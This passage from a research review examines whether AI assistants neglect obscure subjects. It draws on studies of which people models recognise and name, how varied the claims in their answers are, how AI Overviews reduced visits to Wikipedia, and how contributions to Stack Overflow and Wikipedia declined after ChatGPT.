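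| People listed as authors of the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's safety report on that model | 9% |

Li and Shi conclude that models recognise named things that people write about, such as a method or a program, and that titles and medals make little difference. An olympiad medal produces only one line in a results table. Medallists who went on to academic or industrial careers in the United States scored higher than those who worked outside the English-speaking world. Models also recognised independent software more readily than the people who made it. If this pattern holds in other fields, models may recognise a Maricopa dictionary before they can provide any information about the volunteers who compile it.

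In the same study, differences between the people and things accounted for 56% of the variation in scores, and differences between models for only 9%. A person whom one company's assistant doesn't recognise is therefore likely to be unknown to the others too, so switching assistants won't help much. For the 258 news events included, recognition depended on how intense attention was at its peak, not on how long it lasted. Obscure subjects tend to get a slow trickle of attention, if any. This may do equally little for recognition outside the news, but that is a guess.

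There is less evidence on gender and country. Espín-Noboa and Méndez describe a study by Liu and colleagues in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 recognised highly cited scholars more often, and recognition varied by gender and region. Li and Shi also found differences between countries, and between universities even when their researchers had similar citation counts.

*Remembering Unequally* (2025) asked three models to list researchers' co-authors. The lists were better for highly cited researchers, but this advantage was smaller in clinical medicine and in parts of Africa. When the models lacked information about a researcher, some told the user to check Google Scholar but still offered an example list.

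### Whom models name as experts

It is easier for a model to recognize a person when the user supplies the name than to come up with the name itself. If a journalist asks for leading experts in a field, the model has to produce the names, and the journalist won't hear about anyone it leaves out.

In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) sent such requests to six open-weight models three times a day for about a month. They asked for the most influential physicists, experts in particular subfields, scientists active in the 1950s or the 2000s, early-career and senior researchers, and people comparable to a given scholar. They checked the names against the American Physical Society's publication records, which go back to 1893. The models had no web search, and all are now more than two years old.

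Physicists based in the United States make up about 30% of the society's authors but more than half of the models' recommendations. All six models favoured senior and highly cited people. Google's Gemma 2 included Nobel laureates in about half of its recommendations. When asked for only five names, four of the six models named only men.

The subfield results come closest to showing how models handle an obscure subject. Physics education research has about 1,000 authors in the society's records, compared with about 86,000 for condensed matter physics. The models named real physicists from the right field more often for condensed matter, and more of the unverifiable names appeared in answers about physics education research. The models also had difficulty naming early-career researchers.

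Part of this skew comes from the question. A request for the most influential physicists should return highly cited people, and such a list will always look elitist when compared with all authors since 1893. This doesn't explain the skew in answers to prompts for early-career researchers. Barolo and colleagues also note that older tools such as Google Scholar rank largely by citations and so tend to overlook newcomers too. They did not run those tools on the same questions, so the study shows that models favour people who are already famous, but not that they do so more than the older tools.

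On some measures the models were less skewed than the record. Most of them named physicists with Latino and Black names slightly more often than those groups' shares of the society's authors would suggest, though they under-represented Asian names, the largest group. Women's and men's names were both slightly over-represented, because names that the software classed as gender-neutral came up less often. All these categories are guesses from names. When asked for people similar to a randomly chosen, little-known woman in physics, the models also went further down the ranks, naming researchers near the middle of the distribution for publications and citations, although some of these answers were unreliable.

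Espín-Noboa and Méndez extended the audit to 22 models and turned on web search for two Gemini models. With search on, the share of real physicists on the lists stayed the same or rose slightly, but the lists became less diverse in gender and ethnicity, and the people on them had slightly more similar careers. This may be because a search for leading physicists mostly finds prize announcements and lists of famous physicists. Search could help a model answer a question about a little-known physicist who is named in the question, but it seems to lead models back to well-known physicists when the question is open.

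Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, changed the names from one run to the next but not the kind of people named. Asking for a list balanced by gender or ethnicity broadened it, but more of the names then failed to match a real physicist.

The user's location also affects whom assistants name. In a third audit of the series, which the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna summarises, Sanchez-Guzman, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) varied the location given in the prompt. Lists for South Africa contained fewer verifiable scholars. Lists for Japan were accurate but uniform, and dominated by the most productive researchers.

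### Whom models name in a town

Most people with local reputations are not scholars. Żatuchin's test covers three trades in Poland, Ireland, the Netherlands and the Baltic states. Of these studies, it comes closest to testing questions about small communities, although most of its questions were about large cities. The models named an individual in 25.8% of their answers, with Grok doing so in 38.0% and Gemini in 9.3%. Answers that named somebody cited individuals' own websites a little more often than other answers did, and they also cited more property portals and similar directories. The total number of sources made no difference. A personal page may therefore help someone get named, although the study shows only a correlation.

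Żatuchin also collected 939 professionals from LinkedIn, and the models named only 26 of them in all 2,400 answers. That figure overstates the neglect, because 42% of the profiles gave no location more precise than the country, so many of these people may not work in the cities that the prompts mentioned. Żatuchin cites studies by Wilde in which assistants never named 98.8 to 99.6% of 515 Miami-area businesses and 379 health practices. But any list of five dentists in a city with 500 leaves out 99% of them. For the loop, it matters whether different people get different lists, and whether the same few names keep coming up.

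Results on the language of the question were mixed. On nine pairs of exactly translated questions, the models named someone in 36.7% of answers to the English versions and 15.6% of answers to the Polish, Dutch, Lithuanian or Estonian versions. With so few pairs, the difference could be chance (p = 0.074). An earlier study of 66 brands in twelve languages, summarised by Żatuchin, found that models recommended a brand more often when asked in its own language, and that local brands gained far more than global ones.

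Studies like these can also overlook people with unusual names. The software Żatuchin first used to find names could not match any that began with a letter outside the basic English alphabet. One Baltic car salesperson appeared in 19 answers and scored zero every time.

### Which claims and ideas models mention

Models also choose what to say about a subject. Wright and colleagues asked 27 models about 155 topics, with 200 differently worded prompts for each, and broke the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims. They then grouped claims that meant the same thing and measured how varied each model's claims were on each topic with a formula from ecology:

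D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i, and D can be read as the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. Suppose a model's answers about a village contain four different claims. If each accounts for a quarter of the total, D is 4. If one accounts for 70% and the other three for 10% each, D is about 2.6, because most readers will see only the first.

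For comparison, Wright and colleagues measured the text of the top 40 Google results for each topic. The web pages were more varied than every model, scoring 3,110 on average against 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. A statistical model of the whole set estimates a typical score of about 940 from parametric knowledge alone and about 1,600 with retrieval, which closes about 30% of the gap to the web pages. In most families, newer models were more varied than older ones, which is evidence against the idea that AI answers are steadily narrowing.

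Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones, even though they have learned more rare facts. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more and so give the same few statements when asked about a topic repeatedly. Evidently, a model can learn a rare fact and hardly ever include it in its answers.

In this experiment, retrieval made models' answers more varied on average, but it also created a gap between countries. Without retrieval, answers were about as varied on most countries' historical events and public figures as on American ones, and more varied on those of Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. With it, variety increased more for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for the rest. The increase was larger where the search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73), and the search ran from the United States. The benefit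 of retrieval may also shrink if AI-written pages come to fill the search results.

The researchers also checked which of the models' claims appeared in Wikipedia, either in English or in the country's main language. The claims matched the English edition significantly more in five of eight countries, and the local-language edition significantly more in none. Some of this is expected, because the models were answering English prompts. But an English-speaking reader who wants to know how Brazilians describe their own history would get a foreign account more often.

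The gap with web search is limited as evidence in two ways. Hardly anyone reads forty pages on a topic, so the comparison is with what a search makes available rather than what a person takes in. The researchers also chose only topics with a reasonably developed English Wikipedia article, which excludes nearly all obscure subjects, so the results concern less common claims about well-known ones. For Maricopa, only three of the forty web pages might be worth reading.

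A model may also leave out ideas because of post-training, the later stage in which developers shape it into an assistant. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compared eight families of open-weight models before and after this stage. The researchers asked the models for the best or most promising solution to climate change in 64 wordings, 50 times each, and sorted the replies into 48 topics. They also tested four faster, cheaper models from the main companies and one specialised climate model.

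Post-training made models mention renewable energy much more often. The odds of mentioning it were about 45 times higher in the larger post-trained models than in the smaller models before post-training, a change that would raise a model's rate from 20% of answers to about 92%. Social and political approaches and alternative economic systems came up less often. The company models mostly showed the same pattern but mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more often. So developers can change what a model leaves out from one generation to the next, even if what people have written stays the same.

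The prompts asked for a single best solution, sometimes in one sentence, so a model that always gave the best-supported answer would score as narrow. The models were also compared with the unfinished model, not with human writing, and none could search the web. When Peter and colleagues told the company models to brainstorm varied solutions before answering, some of the missing topics came back, though alternative economic systems still hardly appeared. The climate model kept more of the original range.

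The same thing happened when they asked about poverty and homelessness. Universal basic income and retraining became more prominent, and the odds of mentioning landlord reform fell by a factor of about 22. With a drop that large, an idea that had come up in one answer in ten would come up in about one in 200. If post-training does the same to rarely mentioned languages, places and people, link 2 would amplify the gap in the training text whenever a question leaves the choice of subject to the model. But landlord reform is a much-discussed policy, and post-training can't do much to reduce mentions of a subject that the unfinished model almost never mentions.

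## How AI answers change visits to source pages

If an AI Overview explains how Maricopa marks plurals, a student may never open the language's dictionary site. Researchers have good evidence that AI answers reduce visits to source pages in general, but very little on whether obscure pages lose more than popular ones.

### Wikipedia before and after AI Overviews

Wikipedia is a good place to measure the effect because it publishes monthly counts of the readers who reach each article from search engines, and because Google introduced AI Overviews at different times in different countries. Overviews became a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 and in six more countries, including India and the United Kingdom, in August. They reached the European Union only in early 2025. In late 2024, many readers of English Wikipedia therefore saw Overviews, while most readers of the German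 and French editions did not.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this gap to estimate the effect of the Overviews. They matched 499,927 English articles with their German versions and 530,873 with their French versions, and followed the search referrals to each from December 2023 to December 2024. Their method is difference-in-differences. It takes the change in German referrals as an estimate of how English referrals would have changed without Overviews, and attributes the rest of the English change to them. The model for the expected number of referrals is

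E[R] = exp(α + δ + β × English × Post)

Here R is the number of search referrals to one article in one language in one month, α is the article's usual popularity in that language, and δ is anything that affects both editions in the same month, such as holidays. English × Post equals 1 for English articles from May 2024 onwards and 0 otherwise, so β measures how English referrals changed relative to the other edition. Compared with German, β was −0.0561, a fall of 5.45%, since exp(−0.0561) is about 0.9455. Compared with French, β was −0.0494, a fall of 4.82%.

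The paper's averages give the same result. The English articles in the German comparison averaged 4,222 search referrals a month before the rollout and 3,559 after it, so they kept 84.3%. Their German versions went from 624 to 557 and kept 89.2%. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives about 0.945.

| Comparison edition | Change in English referrals | Change in the comparison edition | Estimated effect of Overviews (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan) |
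|---|---|---|---|
| German, to December 2024 | −15.7% | −10.8% | −5.45% |
| French, to December 2024 | −15.8% | −11.5% | −4.82% |
| Japanese, to July 2024 | −15.2% | +1.5% | −16.53% |

Most of the fall in visits to the English edition also happened in the German and French editions, where Overviews can't explain it. The estimate depends heavily on the comparison edition, and using Japanese gives a figure three times as large. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat the Japanese result only as support for the direction of the effect, because that edition has a different kind of audience and they could follow it for only three months before Google launched Overviews in Japan. An earlier version of their study had a larger estimate. Both Xu and colleagues and Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, cite that version for a fall of about 15%.

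To express the loss in visits, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan average the two main coefficients, which gives −0.0527. The English articles received about 1.85 billion search referrals a month after the rollout, averaged over the two samples. That number already reflects the loss, so the calculation has to work back to what traffic would have been:

1.852 billion × (exp(0.0527) − 1) ≈ 100 million visits a month

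Popular pages account for most of this total, which covers only the sampled articles, not all of English Wikipedia. If every article lost the same share, the median article, which got 541 monthly search visits after the rollout, lost about 29 a month. An article at the lower quartile, with 136 visits, lost about seven.

The 5% figure also averages over many readers who never saw an Overview. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google shows Overviews for only some searches. If American readers accounted for the whole fall, their search visits would have dropped by about 13%. Their actual drop was probably smaller, because British and Indian readers also had Overviews from August.

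In one of several checks, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan pretended that the rollout had happened in March 2024 and found no effect. In a tougher check, they tested how far the editions could have drifted apart for other reasons before the result disappeared. The fall remains statistically distinguishable from zero if the monthly drift after May was up to 40% of the largest monthly drift before it for German, and up to 35% for French. They call this considerable robustness, but drift half as large as the earlier maximum would be enough to make the fall statistically indistinguishable from zero.

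Southern (2026) reported in September, in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, that Google disputes the use of referrals as the measure. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, Google's general position is that Overviews make searching easier and send people to helpful pages through their links. Google titled an August 2025 post *AI in search: Driving more queries and higher quality clicks*. Referral counts cannot show whether the remaining visits are better. They can also understate the loss of traffic, because readers who never arrive don't follow links to other articles, and such internal clicks make up roughly 40% of Wikipedia's traffic.

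### Articles missing from the estimate

An article entered the sample only if it existed in both languages and received at least ten search referrals in each edition in every month from December 2023 to April 2024. The researchers had little choice about the threshold because Wikimedia does not publish monthly counts below ten. The larger sample covers about 8% of English Wikipedia's roughly seven million articles, and the rule leaves out most rarely read articles. An article on Maricopa would qualify only if it also had a German or French version that received at least ten search referrals every month.

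The model also gives most weight to heavily read pages. Before the rollout, the average English article in the German comparison had 4,222 search referrals a month but the median had 628, because a small number of articles had very large audiences (the record was 12.5 million in one month). The least-read quarter of the sample, about 125,000 articles, had at most 159 referrals each. Together they received no more than 20 million of the 2.1 billion monthly referrals, or under 1%. If all of these articles had lost every search visitor, the overall estimate would have moved by less than one percentage point.

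Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan chose this weighting because they wanted to know what happened to Wikipedia's total traffic. The usual alternative, a model of the logarithm of traffic, better describes a typical article, but it can get the direction of the effect wrong when one group of pages is much bigger than the other. Their paper gives no separate estimates for popular and little-read articles.

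### Wikipedia's traffic as a whole

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, says in its goals for 2026–27 that nearly 90% of visitors have historically arrived through Google search, a flow it describes as "now in structural decline". In October 2025 it reported that people were viewing about 8% fewer pages than in the same months of 2024. The Foundation's Marshall Miller attributed the fall to generative AI and social media, "especially with search engines providing answers directly to searchers" (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). The Foundation calculated the 8% after improving its bot detection, because some traffic from Brazil that had looked human in May 2025 had turned out to be suspicious. The figure has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to AI answers rather than video apps or other causes.

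Other counts differ a lot. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers publish, reports a 23% fall in visits between 2022 and 2025, or more than 1.1 billion a month, based on data from the analytics company Similarweb. The article's author doubts that AI summaries are the main cause. Google introduced Overviews only halfway through that period. The author also suspects that the real human audience is even smaller, since filters always miss some bots. According to Pew Research Center, automated visitors viewed more than 88 billion pages in 2025, so a small error in telling them from people could change the trend.

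Results for individual language editions are rare. Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, compared 5,000 articles in eight editions to see which topics were losing readers, but all eight are in major languages. Small editions also have few readers to lose, and readership doesn't depend only on how many people speak the language. Hindi is the third most spoken language in the world, but its Wikipedia ranks 25th in page views, according to Pew Research Center.

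### What people do after a search

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of a representative panel of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of the panel's 68,879 distinct Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an Overview and 16% of pages without one.

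These figures do not show that Overviews caused the difference. Overviews appear more often for longer searches and for questions, and people who type a question may want only a short answer. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the search and for individual habits. They reconstructed the results by repeating the searches on 10 and 11 April, so some panelists may have seen a different page.

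In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) used random assignment to isolate the effect of AI Overviews. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 US Chrome users, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of both groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The remaining 295 had to use AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, but many dropped out or found ways around the extension, so the low number of clicks in that group is weak evidence.

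Google had an Overview ready for about 42% of the searches. On those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.61 outside links when the extension hid the Overview and 0.38 when it did not, a reduction of about 38%. The share of searches with no click to an outside site was 54% without the Overview and 72% with it. On the other 58% of searches, where the extension changed nothing, the two groups clicked almost equally often. A June revision put the reduction in clicks at 39.8%, according to PPC Land. Based on the April numbers, people clicked on outside links roughly 16% less often across all searches.

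The experiment is also relevant to Google's defence, because the two groups made about the same number of searches, so Overviews did not generate extra ones. Agarwal and Sen's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* also reports that people who clicked through despite an Overview spent about as long on the websites as people who never saw one, and left them as quickly. The two groups found searching about equally easy and satisfying.

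The loss was mostly among the first three results, and it occurred only when the Overview was at the top of the page. Obscure pages could still lose visits. Big websites usually rank highest, but on a search for Maricopa plurals the first result may well be the dictionary site. The student's search is also likely to trigger an Overview because it is a question. However, people may still click when the Overview is poor, which may happen more often with obscure subjects. Agarwal and Sen planned to compare types of search in a later version, but the April draft has no results by the popularity of the subject or the website.

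There is a little evidence that the quality of an AI's answer affects how many people visit the source page. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues, which found that after ChatGPT launched, Wikipedia articles similar to what it wrote lost more readers than less similar articles. If this holds for obscure subjects, weak model knowledge would protect their source pages for a while, and link 3 would work against the rest of the loop. But Lyu and colleagues studied popular articles, and a confident wrong answer could also keep a reader from clicking.

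### ChatGPT as a source of visitors

Chatbots also send visitors to websites. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) analyzed US households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. The households visited at least one outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google searches. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% never followed a link from it during those ten months.

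These percentages exaggerate the difference in traffic. The paper's totals work out to 0.41 visits per ChatGPT session and 0.51 per Google search, apparently because a few people follow many links. A ChatGPT session can also contain several questions, or none that need the web.

The visits that ChatGPT does generate go to a different mix of websites than Google's. The share going to reference sites was 13 percentage points larger, the share going to academic sites was 5 points larger, and the share going to social media was 16 points smaller. Google's visits were also more concentrated, scoring about 3.5 times as high as ChatGPT's on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Shi and colleagues used this index, which adds up the squares of each site's share and is close to 0 when traffic is spread evenly across many sites. Individual households did not spread their ChatGPT visits more widely, so different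 people probably went to different specialist sites. This is mildly good news for niche websites, but a site can get a larger share of ChatGPT's visits than of Google's and still lose visitors overall if people search on Google less.

People seem to search less after using ChatGPT for a few months. Shi and colleagues compared households that had started using it regularly with households that started later. The earlier group searched more in the first few weeks but about 39% less after 20 to 30 weeks. They do not claim that ChatGPT caused these changes, since people may start using it because their needs have changed.

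### Whether small sites lose more

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, come closest to supporting the worry about the long tail. They followed US users who began using ChatGPT or a similar assistant in 2022 or 2023, 2,041 of them according to UCLA Anderson Review. Searches began to fall gradually about five months after people adopted the tools. Zhang and colleagues summarise the result as a fall of roughly 20% in searches, with browsing losses concentrated on smaller websites. Slides for the paper list Stack Overflow among the sites that lost traffic, and Reddit and Wikipedia among those that did not.

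*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) also used panel data on browsing, from 2019 to 2024, but slides for the paper report that people visited more different websites after they adopted a language model. Both findings could be true. Someone who gives up a weekly visit to a small forum and looks at three new sites once each visits more sites but reads small sites less. In both studies, people chose whether to adopt, and the assistants of 2022 and 2023 mostly answered from what they had learned in training. Today's search-connected assistants might affect small sites differently.

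Xu and colleagues mention some extreme cases, including The Planet D, a travel blog that shut down after its traffic fell by 90% following the launch of Overviews. These cases show how much a small site can depend on search, but we can learn little from them about how common such losses are, because people rarely report on blogs that stay open.

The only results split clearly by size come from Reddit, and they favour small communities. Google shows links to Reddit's adult communities in ordinary search results but bars them from AI Overviews. Zhang and colleagues used this difference to compare 70,683 general communities with 34,329 adult ones between January 2024 and July 2025. After Google expanded Overviews internationally in August 2024, daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of commenters rose by 12.4%.

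| Subscribers in December 2023 | Extra comments a day (Zhang and colleagues) | Rise over the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| 0–238 | 0.7 | 49% |
| 239–2,080 | 6.1 | 56% |
| 2,081–12,385 | 11.1 | 36% |
| More than 12,385 | 35.3 | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Overviews lead people to communities they would not otherwise have found. The true gain for the smallest group could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 1.5 comments a day. Comments rose by an average of 9.2 a day in general communities and fell by 3.4 in adult communities, the comparison group, so the fall accounts for more than a quarter of the estimated overall gain of 12.6. If something else reduced activity in adult communities, such as stricter age checks, the method would wrongly attribute that part of the gain to Overviews.

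Reddit is also an unusual website. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that Overviews cite it very often, following an agreement to share its data with Google, although it often doesn't rank at the top of ordinary results. The gain was larger in communities where people came for discussion (17.6 extra comments a day) than in those where they came for facts (7.7). After Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, the discussion communities' extra gain in comments disappeared, and their extra gain in commenters shrank by 59%. A small community may also discuss a very popular subject, and the Maricopa dictionary has no comment section where a similar gain could occur.

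In an experiment at the Washington Post, AI answers also spread attention more widely. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses 37,561 readers who used the newspaper's own search in October and November 2024. A randomly chosen group saw an AI answer citing up to five articles above the usual results, and collectively their reading became more diverse. But every cited article belonged to the newspaper, so the answer was not competing with another website for readers, and a national newspaper had already chosen to cover all of the subjects.

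### What a test on obscure pages would need

None of these studies measures how visits to pages about obscure subjects changed. Site size is a poor measure of obscurity, as in the comparisons of AI search tools described earlier. A better test would group pages by how often people read them before the rollout and estimate the percentage change in visits for each group, counting every page equally.

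Such a test needs many pages. A page with 20 search visits a month will vary by four or five visits from month to month through chance alone, so a 5% loss, which is one visit, would be too small to detect on a single page. Over 1,000 such pages, the same loss is 1,000 visits out of 20,000, while random variation is only about 140. Real traffic is more erratic, so researchers would want even more pages. Since Wikimedia withholds counts below ten, it would have to publish combined totals for groups of little-read articles.

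Finding a comparison group is harder. Matching an article with its German version works for the French Revolution but not for a village that only one language edition covers. Researchers could instead compare readers of the same page in countries with and without Overviews, or they could hide Overviews at random, as Agarwal and Sen did, and have participants look up assigned obscure subjects. They would also have to record whether an Overview appeared, whether it was correct and which pages it cited. A page that loses a tenth of its 20 monthly search visits would break even if AI citations brought two visits a month, and would come out ahead with more.

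## Whether fewer readers lead to fewer writers

If AI answers reduced the Maricopa dictionary's visitors by a tenth, its volunteers might write less, or they might not notice. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that losing search visits may weaken the incentive to write, but they measured only visits. The best evidence on link 4 is older than AI assistants and comes from a government blocking a website.

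### The block of Chinese Wikipedia

In 2005 the Chinese government blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia in mainland China. Editors elsewhere, such as in Taiwan or Singapore, could still contribute, but they lost many of their readers and fellow editors. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that these editors' contributions fell by 42.8% on average after the block. The smaller group is the most likely cause, because the block was unrelated to the editors' own enthusiasm.

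Economic theory usually predicts the opposite. An encyclopedia is a public good, which everybody can use whether or not they helped to make it, and people in large groups tend to leave such work to others. The remaining editors should therefore have written more when the group shrank. Zhang and Zhu's explanation is that contributors get a social benefit from their work, which grows with the size of the group. In line with this, the editors who valued social benefits most cut their contributions most.

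The block was a far bigger shock than AI Overviews, which reduced English Wikipedia's search visits by about 5%. We can roughly estimate the effect of the smaller loss by assuming that contributions vary as a fixed power of group size. A 5% loss would then reduce contributions by about 4% if the block removed half of the group, or about 2% if it removed 80%. Both shares are guesses for illustration, but they imply that, at link 4, the percentage fall in contributions would be between a third and four-fifths of the percentage fall in readers.

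The block also removed readers and fellow editors at the same time. Zhang and Wang studied the same event in *Network Positions and Contributions to Online Public Goods* and found that an editor's position in the network of people who work on the same articles influenced how much that editor contributed. AI answers take away readers but leave fellow editors in place, at least at first. Editors see their colleagues' corrections and messages, but they see readers only as a number on a statistics page. If the unblocked editors contributed less mainly because they lost their colleagues, losing readers alone would have a smaller effect than the 42.8% suggests.

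### Whether effort follows readers

If volunteers wrote mainly for an audience, the most-read articles would also be the best ones. On English Wikipedia they often aren't. Champion and Hill (2025), in *Countering Underproduction of Peer Produced Goods*, cite an earlier finding that more than 40% of page views went to articles whose quality was lower than their popularity would predict, including many on countries, religions and psychology. They call such articles underproduced, and they measure this as

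underproduction = −ln(quality rank / popularity rank)

where better and more popular articles have higher ranks. Among 1,000 articles, one that ranks 900th in popularity but only 300th in quality scores 1.1. A carefully written village history that ranks 100th in popularity and 600th in quality scores −1.8, so it counts as overproduced.

Champion and Hill studied 42.6 million edits, made from about 9,000 accounts and 4,300 internet addresses between December 2007 and July 2021. People tended to move towards underproduced articles as they gained experience. For account holders, a tenfold increase in the number of edits went with a rise of about a fifth in the ratio of popularity rank to quality rank. Experience explained only about 0.3% of the variation in which articles a given person edited, and Champion and Hill do not claim that it caused the shift. Software rated the articles' quality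 using features such as references and headings.

This drift does little for obscure subjects. A two-line article about a village that nobody looks up ranks low on both quality and popularity, so it is not underproduced, and experienced editors who look for gaps between the two will tend to skip it. Champion and Hill also cite research showing that new contributors start with what they already know. An article on Maricopa may therefore depend less on Wikipedia's veterans than on a newcomer who already knows the language, though nobody has tested this.

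### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow has the most dramatic figures on contributions. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, took these from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions (Cornelißen) |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's launch) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

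The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the true fall is probably steeper. But the monthly number of questions had already dropped by 47% before ChatGPT existed. The Chinese article *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (虎嗅网, 2026) attributes part of the decline to strict moderation. According to the article, moderators closed or other users downvoted nearly half of newcomers' questions from 2014 onwards.

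To separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline, researchers need to compare Stack Overflow with sites that ChatGPT affected less. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) uses four. It includes the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese site for programmers, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. It also includes Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, because the free ChatGPT of the time was bad at mathematics. In data from January 2022 to May 2023, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to these sites after ChatGPT's launch, and the gap had grown to about 25% by the end of April 2023. The true effect was probably larger, because some Russian and Chinese programmers got round the restrictions. The comparison can't be extended to today,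 because good models are now available in both countries and can do mathematics.

Much of this decline bypasses link 4. Programmers who ask ChatGPT instead of posting a question stop being readers and writers at the same time, not because their audience shrank. The drop in answers fits link 4 better. Among people with more than ten earlier posts, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a larger drop in answers than in questions. They suggest that an answer earns its author less recognition when fewer developers are there to see it. Answers may also have dropped simply because there were fewer questions to answer.

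Stack Overflow's archive of more than 24 million questions still exists. In a reply reported in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's head of community argues that people are confusing a change in how programmers reach knowledge with the loss of the knowledge itself. That is a fair point about questions people have already answered, but it doesn't apply to new questions about recently released programming tools.

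### Rare programming topics

Contributions to Stack Overflow have so far tended to fall more slowly for less popular programming languages. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated the change in posts after ChatGPT's launch for 69 languages and compared it with the number of projects using each language on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Posts tended to fall more for more widely used languages (a correlation of −0.45).

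Part of this may come from the researchers' choice to measure each language's change in standard deviations of its own weekly posts. A language with 25 posts a week varies by about five through chance alone, so losing a fifth of its posts is a fall of one standard deviation. A language with 2,500 posts varies by about 50, so the same percentage loss could be a fall of as much as ten standard deviations. However, a separate comparison of more and less popular languages pointed the same way.

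Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, extended the period to November 2025, using 2.3 million questions about 30 programming languages. By then the number of questions was about 80% below its earlier trend. Questions fell for all 30 languages, but more for Python than for languages such as Prolog and Fortran. The number of earlier questions about a language explained about 23% of the differences in how much questions fell. Han and colleagues had no comparison sites, so they can't say how much of the overall fall was due to AI.

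Within Python, the most common fifth of topics lost share and the least common fifth gained it. Han and colleagues found no such shift when they repeated the analysis for 2019 to 2022. They favour the explanation that assistants answer questions well on topics where they had plenty of text to learn from, so people keep asking other people about the rest. If so, weak model knowledge protects contributions, and links 2 and 4 work against the loop. The remaining questions are also harder, with the share that an AI model rated as advanced rising from 15% to 54% after ChatGPT's launch.

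A topic's share of questions can grow while the number it receives falls. If a site loses 80% of its questions, a topic's share has to increase fivefold for it to receive as many as before. The share of questions about OpenAI's programming interface, a rare tag, rose almost 19-fold, but the subject was new rather than neglected. Other "scarce" topics in the study include Kafka and Databricks, commercially important tools that happened to have few Python questions. Scarcity on Stack Overflow is therefore a weak indicator of how obscure a subject is in general.

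Rare topics may have lost whatever protection they had. Han and colleagues counted 52,930 different tags on the site. A question can carry at most five, so the 969 questions of September 2026 used at most 4,845 of them, and more than nine tags in ten received no new question that month. Many had always received few questions, but a subject that used to get two a year now has little chance of getting even those.

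### Wikipedia after ChatGPT

Wikipedia is a better test of link 4 because its readers and writers are mostly different people. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) studied 2,206 English articles that were created since January 2020 and had ranked among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month. They had GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT in 2023, write an encyclopedia article from each title. They then measured how close each real article was in meaning to the model's version and split the real articles into similar and dissimilar groups.

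In the year after ChatGPT's launch, similar articles up to six months old lost about 29,000 monthly views relative to dissimilar ones. They also lost about seven edits a month, but that estimate is significant only at the 10% level. For articles older than ten months, the difference in views remained, but the difference in edits was indistinguishable from zero. Readers seem to have responded more than writers, although Lyu and colleagues point out that writers may respond more slowly.

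These losses were relative, since similar articles changed little after the launch while activity on dissimilar ones rose. The similarity score may also partly reflect how easy it is to guess an article's content from its title, because GPT-3.5 can have read hardly any of these articles. Its training text ended in September 2021, and the articles, which were at most six months old during the study, dated from June 2021 at the earliest. The sampled articles are also among the least obscure on Wikipedia. They make up roughly 0.03% of the English edition, and according to Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, about 59 million of Wikipedia's 66 million articles are in other languages.

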